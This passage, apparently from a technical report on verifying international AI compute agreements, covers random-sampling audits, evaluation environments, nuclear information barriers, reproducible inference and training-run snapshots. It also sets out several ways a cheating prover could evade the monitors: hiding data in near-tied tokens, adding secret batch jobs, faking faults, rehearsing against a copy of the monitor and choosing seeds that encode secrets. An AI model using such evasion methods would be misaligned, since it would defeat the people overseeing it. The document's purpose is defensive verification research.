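ML-DSA may not be the best choice for that part. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found a new way to attack some of the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that cryptographers who assessed the result consider it very far from a practical attack. The NSA's list also includes two signature methods for software and firmware, LMS and XMSS, which are built entirely from hashes. Each of their keys can sign only a limited number of times, which would be a problem for a tap that signed every hash but much less of one for a tap that signed a root every minute.

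### How many records does the verifier need to check?

Commitments stop the prover from changing its records, but the verifier still has to find the false ones. Suppose a share p of all records is false. A record chosen at random is genuine with probability 1 − p. If the verifier checks n records, the probability that all of them are genuine is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

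P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, P is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%.

This calculation assumes that the examiner recognises every violation it sees. That's reasonable for a hash that doesn't match, but much less so for a conversation that might be part of a fraud. If the examiner recognises only half the violations, the effect is the same as halving p. The chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.9995^3,000, or about 78%, and it takes about 6,000 checks to get back to 95%.

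| Share of records that break the rules | Detection with 3,000 checks, if the examiner recognises all violations | If it recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 78% |
| 0.01% | 26% | 14% |

If a cheater knows a disguise that the examiner never recognises, the chance of catching the cheater is zero, however many records the verifier checks.

The size of the fleet doesn't appear in the formula. If 100 of 100,000 records are false, 3,000 checks have about a 95% chance of finding one. If 17 million of 17 billion are false, the chance is practically the same, because each check still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a false record. Opinion polls work the same way, so a large country doesn't need a much bigger sample than a small one.

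The records to check must be chosen at random, in a way the prover cannot predict. Otherwise, the prover could be honest only where it expected a check.

### What a clean result still allows

The formula limits the share of requests that could have broken the rules, but a small share can still be a large number. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that handle 17 billion requests a day. If the verifier checks about 11,000 of those requests and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of all requests broke the rules. But 0.028% of 17 billion is about 4.8 million requests a day.

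How much that matters depends on the rule. If every request takes about the same amount of computing, 4.8 million requests a day would occupy 56 chips, far too few to train a leading model. But 4.8 million messages a day would be more than enough for a covert influence campaign.

The chance of catching a prover that keeps cheating grows over time. If the prover breaks the rules in 0.001% of requests, or 170,000 a day, the verifier has about a 10% chance of catching it on any given day, but about a 96% chance over a month. The verifier checks only one request in 1.6 million, so it will almost certainly miss a single forbidden one. Random checks are therefore unsuitable for an agreement that has to prevent even one dangerous answer.

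False alarms make small violations harder to find. If 0.1% of checks on honest records wrongly report a problem, 10,000 checks will produce about ten alarms even if every record is honest. The verifier would almost never see a clean audit, so it would have to judge whether there were more alarms than normal. If 0.1% of records were false, it would expect about 20 alarms, which would be clearly suspicious. But if only 0.03% were false, it would expect about 13, and an honest prover would produce at least that many about one time in five. Without false alarms, 10,000 clean checks would rule out a 0.03% share of false records with 95% confidence.

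Repeating a failed check helps if the cause was random, such as a memory error in the examiner's computer, but not if a software bug gives the same wrong result every time. The parties therefore need to measure the normal alarm rate before the agreement starts, and to agree on who investigates the alarms that remain.

### When does the risk of being caught deter cheating?

The verifier doesn't need to catch every violation if the risk of being caught deters the prover. Cankaya takes this idea from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, which introduced the covert adversary, a participant who cheats only if the risk of detection is low enough. This falls between the two usual assumptions in cryptography, that participants follow the rules while trying to learn each other's secrets, or that they will do anything to cheat.

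As Cankaya summarises it, cheating doesn't pay if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

For example, if the penalty is ten times the gain, the expected penalty exceeds the gain whenever the chance of detection is above 10%. If 0.1% of records are false, the verifier needs 106 checks to pass that threshold, whereas a 95% chance of detection would take about 3,000.

A cheater could respond by cheating less. If it cuts its violations from 0.1% of records to 0.01%, its risk of detection after 3,000 checks falls from 95% to 26%. But if every violation is worth the same, its gain falls by a factor of ten while its risk falls by a factor of less than four, so it takes on more risk per violation. This doesn't hold when a few records contain most of the value. For example, a state that wants the answer to a single question about a weapon can get nearly all the benefit with almost no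 risk from random checks.

Deterrence also fails if the gain from a violation is greater than the penalty, because the violation is then worthwhile even if detection is certain. This could happen if a government believed that a secret model would give it a lasting military advantage. The penalty also has to be credible. A verifier that badly wants to preserve the agreement may overlook a violation, and the prover may count on that.

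The chance of detection in the condition should be the chance of being caught and blamed. If the verifier detects 95% of cheating but can show that it was deliberate in only one in five of those cases, the prover faces a 19% chance of being caught and blamed. A penalty of ten times the gain would still deter it, but one of five times the gain wouldn't.

Deterrence depends on the prover's own estimate of the risk of being caught. Cankaya points out that a state can build a copy of the monitoring system and practise against it in secret, and it will then use only the attacks that worked reliably. Cankaya proposes combining several kinds of check, so that an attack has to defeat all of them every time. The state also can't be sure that its copy matches the real system, or that the verifier won't examine the same records with better software in a few years. But this uncertainty won't deter a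 state that is confident in its copy or doesn't expect to need the agreement for that long.

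## How can both sides trust the place where evidence is examined?

The prover won't let the verifier read a record, and the verifier won't take the prover's word for what it contains. In the system Cankaya proposes, computers belonging to both sides open the record together to check it in the evaluation environment, whose only connections to outside networks are a few closely watched links.

### One challenge from start to finish

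Suppose the verifier challenges a hash that covers part of a chatbot's answer. It sends the hash into the environment through a data diode, a link that carries light in only one direction. As an extra precaution, the sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The prover also uses splitters to monitor the fibre on both sides of the diode, so it would notice any signal travelling the wrong way.

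The prover then feeds in the preimage, the matching entries from its private manifest and the technical details needed to rerun the model. Splitters send an identical copy to every party's computers. Each computer checks the data against the challenged hash, reassembles the packets into a complete answer, and confirms that the answer matches the manifest. It then reruns the declared model and screens the job against the rules.

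Finally, the computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result leaves through the same kind of gateway that protects the taps. When a record fails, the result can identify the suspicious data by its hashes without including the data itself.

Some device has to turn the prover's files into light before a splitter can copy them. Cankaya hasn't settled how both sides could trust that device. If the device altered a preimage, the hash would at least fail to match.

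### When a challenge breaks down

Cankaya distinguishes three ways in which a challenge can stop early:

- **The preimage is missing or doesn't match its hash.** The prover has failed the challenge outright.
- **The model doesn't reproduce the recorded answer.** The prover may have lied about the model or the job, but the equipment may also be faulty. This calls for an investigation.
- **The computers disagree with each other.** Nothing leaves the environment, and the disagreement itself triggers an investigation. Any of the computers' owners could be responsible, including the verifier.

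Requiring agreement gives every party a veto. A cheating prover could program its computer to disagree whenever a record would incriminate it, so a disagreement must not end the investigation.

### Why use three sets of computers?

The draft recommends at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each has its own "trusted computing base", the hardware and software that its owner must trust for the guarantee to hold. The prover doesn't have to trust the verifier's cluster, because that cluster can't release anything the prover's cluster hasn't confirmed. The same check protects the verifier against a false result from the prover.

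With only two clusters, a disagreement would show that one of them was wrong but not which. A third cluster gives some evidence about which one was wrong, although its result does not settle the disagreement.

The comparison is useful only if the clusters don't share a weakness, so they need different chips and different software. This is hard to achieve because few companies can make advanced chips. Cankaya points to the earlier N-Variant Systems work, which runs several versions of a program and withholds the output until they agree. An attacker then has to find a single input that defeats every version. There is less evidence that this works with different hardware. SAFER PATH, a design for computing safely on untrusted processors, relies on physical differences between the processors, but its prototype used 30 identical ones on a single chip.

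Different computers also have to give identical results, or they would keep blocking each other even when none had been tampered with. A short result such as "pass" is easier to match and leaves less room for hidden messages.

### Supervising hardware that nobody trusts

Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are so complex that even their owner can't be sure they are secure. Cankaya therefore divides each party's system into an "executor", which can be an ordinary AI chip, and an "instructor", a much simpler device that supervises it. The instructor has to be simple enough for its owner to prove mathematically that it works as designed, and may need to be a custom FPGA.

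The instructor gives the executor the inputs of a calculation but withholds the prover's claimed answer. For instance, the prover's manifest might include some of the numbers that the model produced while writing a reply. If a sabotaged executor had those numbers, it could repeat them without doing the calculation. Since it doesn't have them, it has to do the calculation to get them right. The instructor then compares the executor's numbers with those in the manifest, which is simple enough for a small device to do.

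This works less well when the answer is easy to guess. If the executor must decide whether a conversation is part of a fraud, a sabotaged executor could always answer "no" and would usually be right. The instructor could mix in test conversations known to be fraudulent, provided the executor couldn't recognise them as tests. The prover also supplies the inputs, so it could in principle hide the expected answer in them for a sabotaged executor to find.

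The closest existing device Cankaya found is TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" holds back a processor's output until it has checked the processor's work. Its designers simulated it and built an FPGA prototype from only 3,543 lines of hardware code. TrustGuard shows that a small device can supervise a complicated one, but it assumes that everyone trusts the sentry. The sentry also checks the processor's reported results rather than withholding an expected answer.

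### Why a few bits matter

A hidden channel out of the main servers is tolerable if it is slow enough. Cankaya thinks that defences could realistically keep radio signals, power-line signals and similar channels below kilobits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out.

The evaluation environment needs much stricter limits, because the verifier could program its computers there to look for the prover's most valuable secrets. At the same 1,000 bits per second, those computers could send out a page of text in under half a minute. A page might be enough to describe an important training method, and the answer to a yes-or-no question takes only one bit.

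Every monitored data centre would need its own closely guarded server racks. The parties could build fewer racks and share them between data centres, but the prover would then have to send its data off-site in encrypted form. Supplying the racks with power securely is another open problem.

The verifier could also try to extract secrets through the verdicts, for example by submitting a screening program that flags every conversation about missile design, whether or not the conversation breaks a rule. A simple defence is to run only software that both sides have signed, which Cankaya's instructor could enforce. The prover would then see the software in advance and could adapt its future behaviour to it, but it couldn't change the records it had already committed to.

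### How a deliberate fault reveals a secret

Suppose the verifier programs its computer to give a wrong verdict only if the prover's model has more than a trillion weights. A wrong verdict makes the comparison fail, so nothing leaves the environment. But the verifier can infer from the missing result that the model is that large. A single fault of this kind looks exactly like an accident. Cankaya takes this attack from the cryptographers Yen and Joye.

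Cankaya suggests a budget, an agreed rate of faults above which the parties investigate. This allows for ordinary breakdowns while limiting how often the verifier can use the trick.

Cankaya counts one bit per fault, but a fault can reveal more if the verifier sees which challenge failed. Suppose the budget allows one fault in every 1,000 challenges. The verifier's computer could signal the number 614 by failing on the 614th challenge. The choice of one challenge out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, and the choice of three out of 3,000 carries about 32. The parties could avoid this by releasing one combined result for each batch of 1,000 challenges. A failed batch would then reveal only one bit, but an accidental fault would delay the results of the whole batch.

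A fault budget can also help a cheating prover. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,000 challenges will check about three of them. With the same budget, the prover's computer could fake a fault on all three without raising suspicion. The parties would therefore have to repeat any challenge that ended in a fault, preferably on replacement computers. However, each retry gives the verifier's computer another chance to leak information, and Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries would be acceptable.

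### Whose computer, and whose room?

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* addresses the same problem by measuring how much of a data centre's output remains unexplained. The verifier picks a recorded output at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A token that the computation gives a 99% chance carries only about 0.015 bits of unexplained information, while a completely unpredictable token from a vocabulary of 200,000 could carry almost 18. The prover can hide the results of a secret job only in the unexplained part. In a test on a 30-billion-weight model, the method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reduced the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5%.

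The design offers three ways to do the recomputation, which expose the two sides to different risks:

| Arrangement | Whose computer reads the secrets | Main risk to the verifier | Main risk to the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prover recomputes in an enclosure that the verifier controls | The prover's | The computer misreports which program it ran | The enclosure contains hidden sensors |
| The verifier recomputes in an enclosure that the prover controls | The verifier's | The prover tampers with the computer or blocks its result | The computer gets a secret out |
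| A zero-knowledge proof replaces both | The prover's | A flaw in the proof system lets a false claim pass | A flaw in the proof system reveals a secret |

When the prover's own computer does the work, the enclosure prevents it from getting the answer from outside. If the computer can reproduce an output using only the recorded inputs and a model that the prover committed to in advance, that output can contain little of another job's results. This is good evidence against smuggling, but weaker evidence that the prover used an approved model, because the verifier has to rely on the prover's computer to report what it ran.

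The verifier can be more confident about the program if it runs on the verifier's own computer, but the prover then has to let a rival's machine read its secrets. Cankaya's plan is closest to this arrangement, but adds the prover's and the third party's computers as checks. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the problem by showing mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Cankaya keeps this as a backup because such proofs still take a lot of computation.

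### What happened with nuclear warheads

Arms-control specialists have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The usual solution is an information barrier. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) describes this as technology and procedures that keep a host country's secrets from inspectors while assuring them that the result is accurate.

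One of the earliest was CIVET, which Sastre set out at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (1988). Brookhaven built a prototype in the early 1990s with a single custom-made digital circuit board, according to *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001). The device analysed the radiation and gave inspectors only a "go" or "no-go" answer. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999) reports that the US Departments of Energy and Defense tried it on warheads and warhead components in several exercises.

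Sandia National Laboratories built two more devices, which Seager describes in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (2007). TRADS checked whether an object contained more than a declared mass of plutonium and whether the plutonium was weapons-grade. It displayed only "yes", "no" or "failure". TRIS compared an object's radiation with a stored template, allowing a different margin of error in each energy range. The margin was 1% around the main signals from plutonium-239 but 20% around those from americium-241, whose amount varies between batches of plutonium.

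Each device contained two processors. The "red" one read the secret measurement, and the "black" one ran the keypad and display and received only harmless messages from the red one. Inspectors could scan the metal case in about ten minutes to find holes that someone had drilled and plugged. They could also enter a key, have the device hash its built-in software with that key, and compare the result with the hash from an identical device known to be genuine. But a sabotaged processor could store a clean copy of the software to hash while running different software.

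These devices did far less than an AI evaluation environment would have to, yet both sides found them hard to trust. Seager explains that inspectors brought their own equipment under earlier treaties, but for warheads the host country would probably insist on supplying it. Alexander Glaser, a nuclear disarmament researcher at Princeton, warned that such a host "can design a machine that always gives you a green light", quoted in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). If the inspectors supplied the equipment, the host would have to worry about what it might leak. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* finds that information barriers have helped reassure hosts but made it hard for inspectors to trust the equipment.

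*Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) reports that Russian weapons scientists evaluated Sandia's processor and then started developing their own. In 2019, Princeton University reported that there was still no trusted device for nuclear disarmament.

Glaser and his colleague Moritz Kütt suggested using the 6502, a processor from the 1970s that powered early home computers. Its designers had no idea anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to build in a way to cheat. *Hardware Security at the Limit* describes a version that stores secrets only on punched cards. The 6502 won't help with AI, because it can address only 64 kilobytes of memory and a large model needs hundreds of gigabytes.

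*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes a design closer to Cankaya's plan. The host supplies the red processor, the inspectors write its software, and each side brings its own black processor. Cankaya goes further by giving each side a complete computer, so nobody has to build the single trusted machine that nuclear specialists have failed to produce.

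But this also means the prover has to let a rival's programmable computers read its secrets. TRADS and TRIS used only volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. AI servers usually contain permanent storage as well, so the prover probably wouldn't let the verifier's computers leave the building intact. That would make it difficult for the verifier to take them home and check whether the prover had tampered with them.

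## How does re-execution confirm a claim about inference?

The evaluation environment reruns the declared model to check that it produced the recorded answer. A match supports the prover's declaration, but it doesn't show whether the rules allowed the model or how people used the answer.

Re-execution is complicated because a model often gives different outputs for the same input, even without tampering.

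### Why the same model gives different numbers

AI chips work with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, the values it can represent are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 becomes 100,000,000. The order of a sum then changes the result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

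Running a model consists mostly of computing long sums. To save time, a chip splits each sum into parts, adds up the parts at the same time and combines the subtotals. Anything that changes the split can change the rounding.

One cause of differing results is the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software picks a kernel, a small program for one operation on the chip, based on batch size, and different kernels split the sums differently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the number of other requests in the batch could change a result, but their content never did. Software updates can also change the kernels, and each generation of chips groups additions differently.

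The parallel layout, meaning how a model is spread over several chips, can change the result. If every chip holds a slice of each layer, the chips compute partial sums and then combine them, so the number of chips affects the rounding. The result stays the same if each chip holds complete layers, because it only passes finished numbers to the next chip.

These differences start out tiny. For a model that turns text into lists of numbers, *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that changing the batch size shifted the numbers by about 10^-7 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^-4 in 16-bit arithmetic. But a language model scores every possible next token, and a tiny shift can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may change completely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a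 large Qwen3 model received the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token.

### What unexplained differences cost each side

A prover can hide messages from the verifier in its choice between nearly tied tokens. It could also add a secret job to a batch of declared requests, and the only trace in the declared answers might be a change in the rounding.

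A verifier that demanded a perfect match between the original and replayed answers would often falsely accuse an honest prover. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest answers from four models and found at least one mismatched token in 41–87% of them.

The verifier can either accept small differences and limit what they could hide, or get enough information about the original run to reproduce it exactly.

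### Accepting small differences

In DiFR, the verifier feeds the recorded question and answer through the model together instead of generating the answer again, which would take three to five times as long. This gives the model's scores at every position based on the recorded words before it, so one mismatched token doesn't affect the scores at later positions.

The verifier also needs the seed, the number from which the software generated its random choices. A common way to choose a token is to add a random number to each token's score and take the highest total. With the seed, the verifier can add the same random numbers, and it then picks the same token as the prover more than 98% of the time. When the two differ, DiFR measures how far apart they are:

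gap = highest total − total of the recorded token

For example, suppose "big" has a total of 5.30 and "large" has 5.29. If the record says "large", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of 4 is much more suspicious, but in one honest set-up about one token in 1,000 had a gap at least that large, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on Nvidia A100 and H200 chips. They compared honest runs with runs that deviated from the declared settings. In some of the deviating runs, they compressed the weights to 4 bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run but less accurate. In others, they stored the model's working memory at lower precision, used the wrong seed, or raised the temperature setting, which makes the choice of tokens more random.

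The table gives the results for the hardest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores cover only detection thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest token batches.

| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
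| Working memory at lower precision | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the verifier used the same type of chip and the same software as the prover, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature.

Detecting a subtle deviation thus takes more tokens than a typical answer contains. DiFR is well suited to catching a company that secretly serves a compressed model to all its customers, but much less suited to catching one that does this in one answer out of a thousand.

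The token check requires almost nothing of the prover, which only has to record the seeds. Karvonen and colleagues also designed a more sensitive check, in which the prover saves a compressed sample of the model's intermediate numbers. It detected 4-bit weights within about four tokens. Detecting the change in working memory almost perfectly required saving less than half a byte per token when both sides used H200s, but 30 bytes when the prover used an A100 and the verifier an H200. However, this check can't show that the model wrote the text, because a prover could write any text, run it through the declared model and save the matching numbers.

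A bad score doesn't prove dishonesty. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered the same Llama model. Two of the services that scored badly wrapped customers' questions in an older format, which probably explained much of the discrepancy. The manifest would have to specify details like this, or an honest prover could fail because of them.

### How much could still leak?

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* uses the same kind of score to limit what a prover could hide. At each position, the verifier works out which tokens it would accept. The prover can't hide anything at a position with only one acceptable token. A choice between two acceptable tokens can carry one bit, and a choice among four can carry two. In tests on four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, only about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token. If each of those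 positions had two, the prover could hide an average of 0.02 bits per token.

With the limit of less than 0.5% mentioned earlier, a one-terabyte model that could otherwise leak in a day would take more than 200 days. The result assumes that the logs and the verifier's software are trustworthy and that the prover can't predict which answers the verifier will check.

The false-alarm rate is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 1%, but the list of results gives 0.01%. If the rate is per token and errors are independent, a 500-token answer has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm at 0.01% and a 99% chance at 1%.

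Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried an alarm based on this method, adding their own rule that a single token in the most suspicious category would set it off. Within 250 answers, the alarm went off for nearly every stream of honest traffic. It also missed every attacker who didn't know the seed, because those attackers used only tokens that the model ranked highly.

Their alternative builds up evidence over many answers. As an illustration, suppose 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch that is hard to blame on rounding. The verifier starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 2.8 after each answer with such a mismatch, and by 0.8 after each answer without one. For an honest prover, the average multiplier is:

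0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

The score therefore tends to rise only if suspicious mismatches become more common than they should be. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200, and an honest prover has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching it. After allowing for errors in measuring the honest rate, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues put the total risk of a false alarm at no more than 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. This limit holds only if the questions, model and equipment stay similar to those used to measure the honest rate.

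The test caught attackers who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed could use only near-ties and was harder to catch. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, such an attacker sent about 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without raising an alarm. At that rate, the 200,000-chip data centre from the earlier estimate could leak a one-terabyte model in about eight days. The verifier could check far more than 250 answers in that time, but it isn't clear that this would be enough to catch the attacker.

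### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya proposes to remove the uncertainty by recording everything that affects the rounding:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the parallel layout
- the software versions, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at every forward pass

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one whole number per pass. If the server processes some prompts while generating answers to others in the same pass, it must also record each request's stage and length. The verifier also needs the seed and sampling settings to reproduce the chosen tokens as well as their scores.

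Cankaya tested two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, unmodified. Under the same conditions, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different physical chips of the same type. Some models with compressed weights were exceptions because their kernels used atomic addition, in which different parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. For one Qwen model, switching to another kernel solved the problem.

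The verifier doesn't need to own the same chips. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia chip. Its predictions for the main parts of Qwen3-4B matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In one test of the model's attention calculations, all 71 million intermediate numbers were correct. But on the H100, 38% of the numbers from one operation were wrong for a 100-token text, though the errors were gone at 250 tokens. The errors occurred because Nvidia's software used a proprietary kernel that the emulator didn't cover.

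The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Cankaya expects the emulator to extend to them, and found that several mixture-of-experts models gave identical bits when rerun on real chips.

Rerunning the work on a different type of chip is a poor substitute for emulation. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100, the differences between the chips masked the effect of batch size, so a secret extra request would have gone undetected. Even an exact replay might miss an extra request, because some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results, and for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the results while the model processed the prompt. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose rounding reveals properties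 such as batch size.

Cankaya argues that the extra work for the prover should be small, but does not measure it. The prover needs only a hash of one set of numbers from the end of the calculation, because almost any earlier change would alter the hash. It doesn't have to store all the intermediate numbers.

The verifier's costs depend on how much it samples. Cankaya considers 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, handled by a model that uses 100 billion weights for every token. At two operations per weight, the total is:

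2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 operations

Three server processors could do the raw arithmetic in a day, but emulation would multiply that number by at least ten. Checking ten times as many requests, each with 100,000 tokens, would take about 275 processors for the raw arithmetic alone and at least 2,750 with emulation.

Exact checking avoids false alarms caused by rounding but risks false alarms caused by record-keeping errors. If an honest prover logs one batch size incorrectly, the record may fail an exact check, though it would probably pass a statistical one.

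Letting the prover choose the seed is also unsafe, because it could try 1,000 seeds and declare the one whose answer best encodes a secret, and the replay would still match perfectly. The seed should therefore come from the two sides' coin flip, like the random values in commitments.

### Fixing the order of addition

The parties could instead require every computer to add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind for customers who rent computing from companies they don't trust. The customer gives the same job to two companies. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their intermediate steps to find the first operation on which they disagree, and reruns only that operation. If at least one company is honest, the customer gets the correct result. A similar search could help settle disagreements between the clusters in the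 evaluation environment.

This works only if honest computers always get exactly the same result, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order of operations. When a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, every number in the result is a separate sum. RepOps can compute many of these sums at once, but it adds the terms within each sum one after another in a fixed order.

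RepOps slows inference considerably. Inference took 58% longer for a Llama model with one billion weights on an A100, and 98% longer for one with eight billion weights on an A100 with more memory. On an older T4 chip, the smaller model took more than three times as long. RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single chip. Companies usually run large models at lower precision across many chips, so switching to RepOps would probably slow their inference by more than it did in these tests.

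Fixing the order of operations on one type of chip, so that the batch size no longer affects it, adds less overhead. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab lost about 20% of its processing speed this way, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the kernels behind its V4 model. The prover then doesn't need to log the batch size, but the verifier can no longer detect a secret request in the batch by its effect on the rounding of the other requests.

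Whole numbers avoid the problem because adding them involves no rounding, as long as the total fits in memory. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system that uses only whole numbers and gives identical results on ordinary processors and AI chips. In a test on an image model, it selected the same pixels as the floating-point version, but the underlying scores differed by up to 0.049. A replay in whole numbers therefore wouldn't exactly match answers from the original model, so a prover would have to serve customers with the whole-number version.

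## How can a past training run be checked from its records?

An answer from a chatbot takes seconds to replay, but a training run can last for months, and every step depends on the ones before it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government would need as much computing power as all the developers combined to rerun every training run in full. The verifier therefore reruns small pieces of the run and checks the rest with tests that need less computing power.

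Shavit's 2023 proposal was an early attempt to do this for AI. It compares snapshots from the chips with the prover's own history of the training. Shavit presents it as a high-level design with open problems, so it is now most useful as the starting point for later work.

### Snapshots from the chips

A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so each chip holds a slice of the weights and updates it at every step. Shavit proposes changing each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. At random moments, the firmware would freeze the chip, copy its slice of the weights to the prover's storage and keep a hash of the copy. The timing would be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy was made.

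Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips, or the prover sends the servers to a neutral site. The inspectors check each chip's serial number, collect its hashes and look for signs of tampering. The prover then has to show which training run produced each hash. This applies to small runs too, because one slice of weights doesn't show how large the run was.

The scheme depends on several assumptions. The verifier needs a reliable list of who owns every chip, which Shavit considers feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat the chip's security, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage. The most dangerous models must also still need large training runs on specialised chips.

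A more awkward problem is that the firmware can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. So some chips would have to be exempt, and the scheme guarantees nothing about what runs on them.

### How many chips to inspect

A snapshot taken before a training run reaches the compute limit doesn't prove a violation, because the prover could have stopped there. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching a run that reaches at least twice the limit. If the limit is 2.56 × 10^24 operations, about what Google used to train PaLM, the second half of a run of exactly twice that size would occupy about 81 chips for a year at 10^15 operations per second each.

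The chance that a single inspection finds evidence is:

(chips in the run ÷ all the prover's chips) × (1 − e^(−snapshots per day × days covered))

The second part, the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot, is 95% if a chip saves one every ten days on average and inspections cover the last 30 days. If the prover owns 100,000 chips, each inspection has about a 0.077% chance of success. The verifier then needs about 3,000 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching the run, by the earlier sampling formula.

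| Limit on a training run (operations) | Inspections per year, 100,000 chips | Inspections per year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Fleet size matters here, although it made no difference when the verifier sampled records with a fixed share of violations. A secret run needs the same number of chips whether the prover owns 100,000 or 10 million, so it is harder to detect in a larger fleet.

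Shavit also estimates how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for runs of about 10^25 operations. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as those in the table, the verifier would need 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

These numbers are for chips that always run at full speed. At 40% utilisation, a cheater would need 2.5 times as many chips and would be easier to catch. But the numbers hold only if inspectors can tell from a snapshot whether the run broke the rules, which depends on the prover's records.

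### What the prover's records contain

Shavit calls these records a training transcript. It has three parts:

- the settings, including the random seed
- the training data, in the order the model received it
- checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals

Each checkpoint may take up terabytes of storage. The prover at first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript, and later opens the transcript on isolated computers that both sides trust.

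Suppose the verifier wants to check steps 4,200 to 4,300. The computers load the checkpoint from step 4,200, repeat the next 100 steps with the recorded data and settings, and compare the result with the recorded checkpoint from step 4,300. The two rarely match exactly because of rounding differences, so Choi and colleagues divide the distance between them by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the replay ended 0.1 units from the recorded checkpoint, the error is 1%. The parties have to agree on how much error to accept.

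This method comes from Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 scheme for proving who trained a model. It only had to stop someone from falsely claiming a model for less than the cost of training it. Here the prover knows the real training history and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the original run.

### Why random segments aren't enough

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the prover saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. This gives 1,000 segments, and rerunning 30 of them takes about 3% of the compute used for training. The chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, if 10% of the segments are false, but 3% if only one is.

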